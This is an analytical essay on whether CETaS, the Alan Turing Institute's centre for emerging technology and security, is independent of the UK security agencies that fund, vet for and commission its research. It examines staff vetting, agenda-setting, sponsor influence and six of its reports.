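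The constitution limits what EPSRC and the universities can do to the institute, but CETaS has less protection because it is only a unit within the institute. The trustees could replace its director, merge it with one of the defence laboratories or close it, as long as they followed employment law and kept to their contracts. A government could therefore change CETaS by persuading the trustees, without having any power over the centre itself.

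## How security ties bear on CETaS's research and publications

CETaS's closeness to the security agencies could bias its work even if nobody ever censored a report. The argument for this has three steps:

- CETaS depends on the agencies for commissions, for access to officials and for the clearance of its staff.
- Researchers avoid work that could cost them any of these.
- The centre's subjects and findings therefore lean toward what its partners want.

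It is unclear from the accounts how far CETaS depends on security funding, but there is better evidence about staff and access. It is much harder to show that researchers hold back, because there is no record of studies that nobody proposed.

### Staff and vetting

In August 2026, CETaS advertised for a research associate who had to be eligible for Security Check clearance, the vetting level for regular access to secret material. The Alan Turing Institute also told candidates that "HMG Defence and Security Partners" might check them before it made an offer. By applying, candidates agreed that the institute could pass on their name, date of birth and home address.

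A central government service normally vets people after an employer has chosen them. At CETaS, the partners, who are among the organisations it studies, can intervene before that choice is made. They may be able to rule out a candidate, though they don't choose who gets the job. There is no evidence that they have done so because of someone's opinions, and a centre that interviews intelligence officers has good reason to employ people who can enter their buildings. Still, a researcher who had spent years criticising GCHQ might not bother to apply.

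The advertisement also describes stricter rules for many other jobs in the institute's defence and national security programme, usually requiring five to ten years' continuous residence in the UK or another NATO country. The partners' restrictions can also bar people because of their current or past nationalities, foreign connections or place of birth. If such rules applied to a CETaS project on surveillance, they could exclude people with family in countries the agencies regard as hostile, who may know most about how surveillance affects their communities.

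The post was for one year, with a possible extension, and its duties included helping to find new collaborations or funding. Someone in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with likely customers. But short contracts are common in university research, and the new funder could just as well be a foundation.

Some of CETaS's senior researchers worked on agency-sponsored research before the centre existed. Alexander Babuta, its director in 2024, led a GCHQ-sponsored project on AI and national security at RUSI in 2019-20, according to RUSI's *Alexander Babuta*. He then moved to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. Babuta wrote RUSI's 2020 study of AI and national security with Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald, and all three later wrote for CETaS. GCHQ drew on the study for its 2021 paper on AI ethics, *Pioneering a New National Security*, according to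 Northumbria University's *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'*. GCHQ said in the paper that it was sponsoring ethics work through the Alan Turing Institute "and other civil society institutions".

These careers suggest a different explanation for any tendency in CETaS's work to favour the agencies. Agencies commission people whose approach they already know, and people who think the agencies should use AI carefully are more likely to want to work at CETaS. CETaS's reports could therefore favour the agencies without anyone withholding criticism. If so, replacing the agencies' money would do little to change this, but hiring people from other backgrounds might.

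### Who chooses the subjects

Officials appear to help set CETaS's agenda even when they have not commissioned a study. A steering committee of policymakers and practitioners guides the focus of CETaS's papers to make sure they have an impact, according to *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper*, in which the doctoral training centre Safe and Trusted AI announced a CETaS report on generative AI. The announcement does not name the members, and guiding a paper's focus gives them less influence than choosing its subject would. But if the committee judges impact by whether officials can use the results, it will tend to favour questions that officials are already asking.

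An agency has more direct influence on a study it commissions. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, examined how analysts should communicate "AI-enriched intelligence", which comes partly or wholly from machine learning, to senior decision-makers. That question presupposes that the agencies will use AI, and the researchers concluded that choosing not to use it could breach the profession's own standard of comprehensive coverage.

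They left four topics for future research:

- operational and tactical decisions
- AI-enriched intelligence from allies
- attacks on the agencies' AI systems
- the use of AI-enriched intelligence to justify investigations or applications for warrants.

Warrants matter most to the people under surveillance, because an agency applying for one must show that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. An error by an AI system at that stage could lead directly to an intrusion into someone's life. Hughes and colleagues openly left the subject out and recommended that someone study it. They did not explain whether they or their sponsors made that decision.

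CETaS returned to AI in intelligence assessment a year later with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Their *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) examined whether current AI systems could assess geopolitical events and help governments avoid surprise, and what this would cost.

The wider institute has moved toward CETaS's subjects. *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the institute asked Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to advise its board on supporting the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that a year later George Williamson, the institute's chief executive, said its main focus would be "national resilience", including work on spotting state-backed disinformation. CETaS has published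 on disinformation since its first day, so it probably has less to change than the institute's health or climate researchers.

Williamson also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities some in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity. In 2023, CETaS held a workshop on the long-term security risks of AI. If its researchers wanted to study extinction risk now, they would have to propose it under a chief executive who doubts those figures.

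### Six reports compared

A comparison of several reports can show whether CETaS's conclusions change with the sponsor. Besides the study for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, five reports cover a good range of its work:

- Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, examined how to judge whether automated analysis of personal data is proportionate.
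- *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* presents a survey and a citizens' panel.
- *Securing the UK's Research Ecosystem* is about protecting AI research from espionage and theft, as Say, in *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*, reported.
- Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, studied the supply of and demand for services that check AI systems.
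- A report from April 2026 identified 15 technical approaches that could shape the next generation of AI, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*.

| Report | Who commissioned, supported or joined it | Whose views it draws on | Main proposals or findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy intrusion, 2023 | Co-authors from Glasgow and Northumbria universities | Officials, security and police staff, outside legal experts | A framework of six factors for judging intrusion |
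| Strategic decisions, 2024 | Commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation; supported by the institute's defence programme | 30 analysts and officials in interviews and focus groups; 16 senior officials in an exercise; a few academic and industry experts | Guidance, training, briefings and accreditation of AI systems |
| Public attitudes, 2025 | Polling by Savanta; panel through Hopkins Van Mil | 3,554 adults in a poll; 33 people on a panel | Strong support for data processing, but less among young and vulnerable adults |
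| Research security | Say names no sponsor | Say lists no participants | Security training as a condition of grants; risk checks before publication |
| Assurance market, 2026 | Supported by a centre at Imperial College London | 15 interviews with government and industry | Clearer requirements, training and certification of providers |
| Future of AI, 2026 | Horton names no sponsor | Horton lists no participants | A standing AI assessment function, secure test facilities and faster adoption |

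Most of the proposals would help the state use AI or protect it. The recommendations on research security, for example, would benefit one of the institute's own partners. CETaS wanted universities to give new staff and postgraduate researchers training accredited by the National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, as a condition of grant funding. It also wanted major AI journals to adopt standard risk assessments before publication. These measures would give the security services more influence over universities. But CETaS also urged the authority to declassify and publish cases of threats that had been stopped.

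The choice of interviewees may contribute to the lean. Karner and colleagues interviewed government representatives and companies in the assurance market, most of whom would benefit if it grew. They did not interview people whom a faulty police or intelligence system might harm. The project's purpose was also close to government policy. Imperial College London described it as support for the government's AI ambitions and its mission for economic growth.

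But the Imperial-backed paper is much like the one for GCHQ. Both accept that the security services should use AI, and recommend checks and training to make it reliable. If the agencies' money were the main cause of the lean, the study they commissioned should show it more strongly. Six reports are too few to rule out an effect, but a shared outlook explains the similarity better than payment does. Some of the lean also comes from the subject, since a centre for security policy will mostly suggest ways to improve security. A fairer test would therefore compare its reports with work on the same questions by researchers with different funding.

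In January 2026, the assurance paper still gave CETaS's original aim of informing UK security policy. CETaS therefore probably adopted its newer aim of strengthening UK security after the technology secretary's letter of July 2025, unless the paper's description was already out of date.

### Control over the text

The report for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation has a standard disclaimer that all views are the authors' own. It shows who is responsible for the findings, but not whether a sponsor could have delayed or stopped the report. Determining that would require the terms of the commission, which the report does not include.

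In their acknowledgements, Hughes and colleagues thank Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and Rupert Barrett-Taylor for comments on an earlier version, along with four people named only as Vivien, Rosie, Tom and Emily. They also say that someone called Sam contributed "throughout the research". Serving intelligence officers often use only a first name in public, so some of these people probably worked for the agencies. The paper also cites a 2023 CETaS paper on large language models with a co-author named as "Adam C", who may have been an official too.

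Authors may show a sponsor a draft so that its staff can correct mistakes and point out classified details the authors must remove. The staff can also press for gentler conclusions, and outsiders who haven't seen the drafts can't tell whether they did or whether the authors gave way.

The director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee called the report "welcome" and "groundbreaking" in their foreword, so they almost certainly knew its conclusions before publication. A foreword from agency heads helps a report reach senior officials, but they are unlikely to write one for a report that embarrasses them. Researchers who want such a foreword therefore have a reason to be tactful.

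The government's news release, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, called both CETaS and the report "independent", though it also named the two sponsors. Hughes and colleagues similarly described RUSI's 2020 study as an "independent review" without mentioning in that passage that GCHQ had sponsored the project or that Babuta, one of their co-authors, had led it. In both cases, "independent" seems to mean little more than that the authors worked outside government.

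The best evidence of editorial control would be a sponsor blocking a report it had commissioned. There is no public record of this happening at CETaS, but a blocked report would be unlikely to leave one. CETaS could reduce the doubt by publishing a list of its commissions, including those that led to no public report.

### Criticism of the government

CETaS has published criticism of its parent institute's partners, including the Ministry of Defence. In the assurance paper, Karner and colleagues reported that interviewees called defence's ability to assure AI systems "nascent", "not mature" and "in an exploratory phase". One said that colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". The paper also criticised policing, where secrecy had led some organisations to keep using the same few vetted companies. It was more favourable about the intelligence agencies, but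 the judgement that they generally did assurance well came from a single interviewee in government.

The study for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation contains warnings as well as encouragement. Hughes and colleagues wrote that AI systems can amplify bias, that people often cannot tell how a system reached its conclusion, and that decision-makers' technical knowledge "varied greatly". They wanted a formal accreditation programme to check that systems met minimum standards. Each organisation would still be responsible for testing its own systems, and the expertise for accreditation would come from the intelligence community and the rest of government. The proposal would add a check on the agencies without giving an outside regulator power over them.

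The public attitudes study also found that people do not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human analysis. This was awkward for the agencies, because supporters of bulk surveillance have often argued that a computer intrudes less since nobody sees most of the data. People also cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. The main result still suited the agencies, as more people supported than opposed their processing of even identifiable medical data, according to Computer Weekly. Computer Weekly also quoted Sir Brian Leveson, whose office oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, warning that AI could allow investigations to cover far more people than before.

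Some of CETaS's work also involves people who oversee surveillance. Muffy Calder, a co-author of the privacy report, chaired the Technology Advisory Panel of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, according to IPCO's *Register of Interests* (2023). The report proposes a framework to help security and police organisations minimise intrusion, according to the University of Glasgow's *UofG researcher co-authors report on privacy intrusion and national security*. The framework could lead an agency to drop a particular search, but it is based on the assumption that automated surveillance will continue.

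In *The Future of Biometric Technology for Policing and Law Enforcement*, Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied how the UK should regulate technologies such as facial recognition. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, welcomed their attention to human rights, public trust and independent oversight (*Commissioner welcomes CETaS report*). His approval is more telling than a minister's would be, because his job is to oversee how the police use biometric data.

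These cases are evidence against the view that CETaS only repeats what its partners want to hear. But criticism of how well an organisation uses AI can help that organisation ask for more staff and money. Stronger evidence of independence would be a report commissioned by GCHQ or MI5 that recommended its sponsor give up a power or stop using a tool. None of the six recommendations in the 2024 study calls for either.

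### The case for working closely with the agencies

Defenders of CETaS's close ties to the security agencies can point to evidence that outsiders could not have gathered. For the 2024 study, CETaS ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented threat to an election, using fictional results from an AI system. In the wider research, decision-makers trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and they were readier to rely on it when other sources agreed. CETaS acknowledged that officials might have behaved differently because they were being watched. Other researchers would struggle to check the results, since they would need the same access.

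Officials may also be more likely to use advice from people who understand their work. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to consider the 2024 findings carefully. An earlier CETaS project offers more concrete evidence. CETaS (2024) warned that AI systems bought from companies might not meet the security, ethical and legal standards for national security work. It proposed a "system card", a document in which a supplier records details such as how a system performs and where its parts come from. The government included the method in its portfolio of AI assurance techniques as *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*. According to the entry, suppliers may be reluctant to share all the information needed for the card.

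The card's inclusion in the portfolio does not show that an agency has used it. Even if agencies did adopt CETaS's advice, critics could say they did so because it suited them. Evidence that an agency had changed a practice it wanted to keep would be much more persuasive.

The case for access is also stronger for some studies than for others. CETaS needed the agencies' help to observe senior officials, but it could survey the public or assess new AI techniques without it. It could therefore plan and review such projects without involving the agencies, even if it worked closely with them on others.

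### Critics and defenders

Most of the public criticism since 2025 has been about the institute, especially its management, value for money and turn toward defence. It does not show that CETaS's reports are biased. In 2026, for example, UKRI's Charlotte Deane said the institute had value and potential but needed "significant change". UKRI wanted the institute to do more security research, so her comment was hardly an objection to that work.

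Williamson has defended the institute's new direction, arguing that Britain should not depend entirely on AI it cannot inspect or control. He said this after the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's leading models in June 2026, Stan reported. His argument supports research on national resilience but does not address how much influence the security agencies should have over CETaS.

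CETaS's named supporters include Plastow and Paul Killworth, the government adviser who endorsed the centre at its launch. According to techUK, Killworth called it "an innovative approach" that would help the UK remain a leading voice in international security. The lack of equally prominent critics is only weak evidence in CETaS's favour, because few people outside government can check research based on confidential interviews with intelligence staff.
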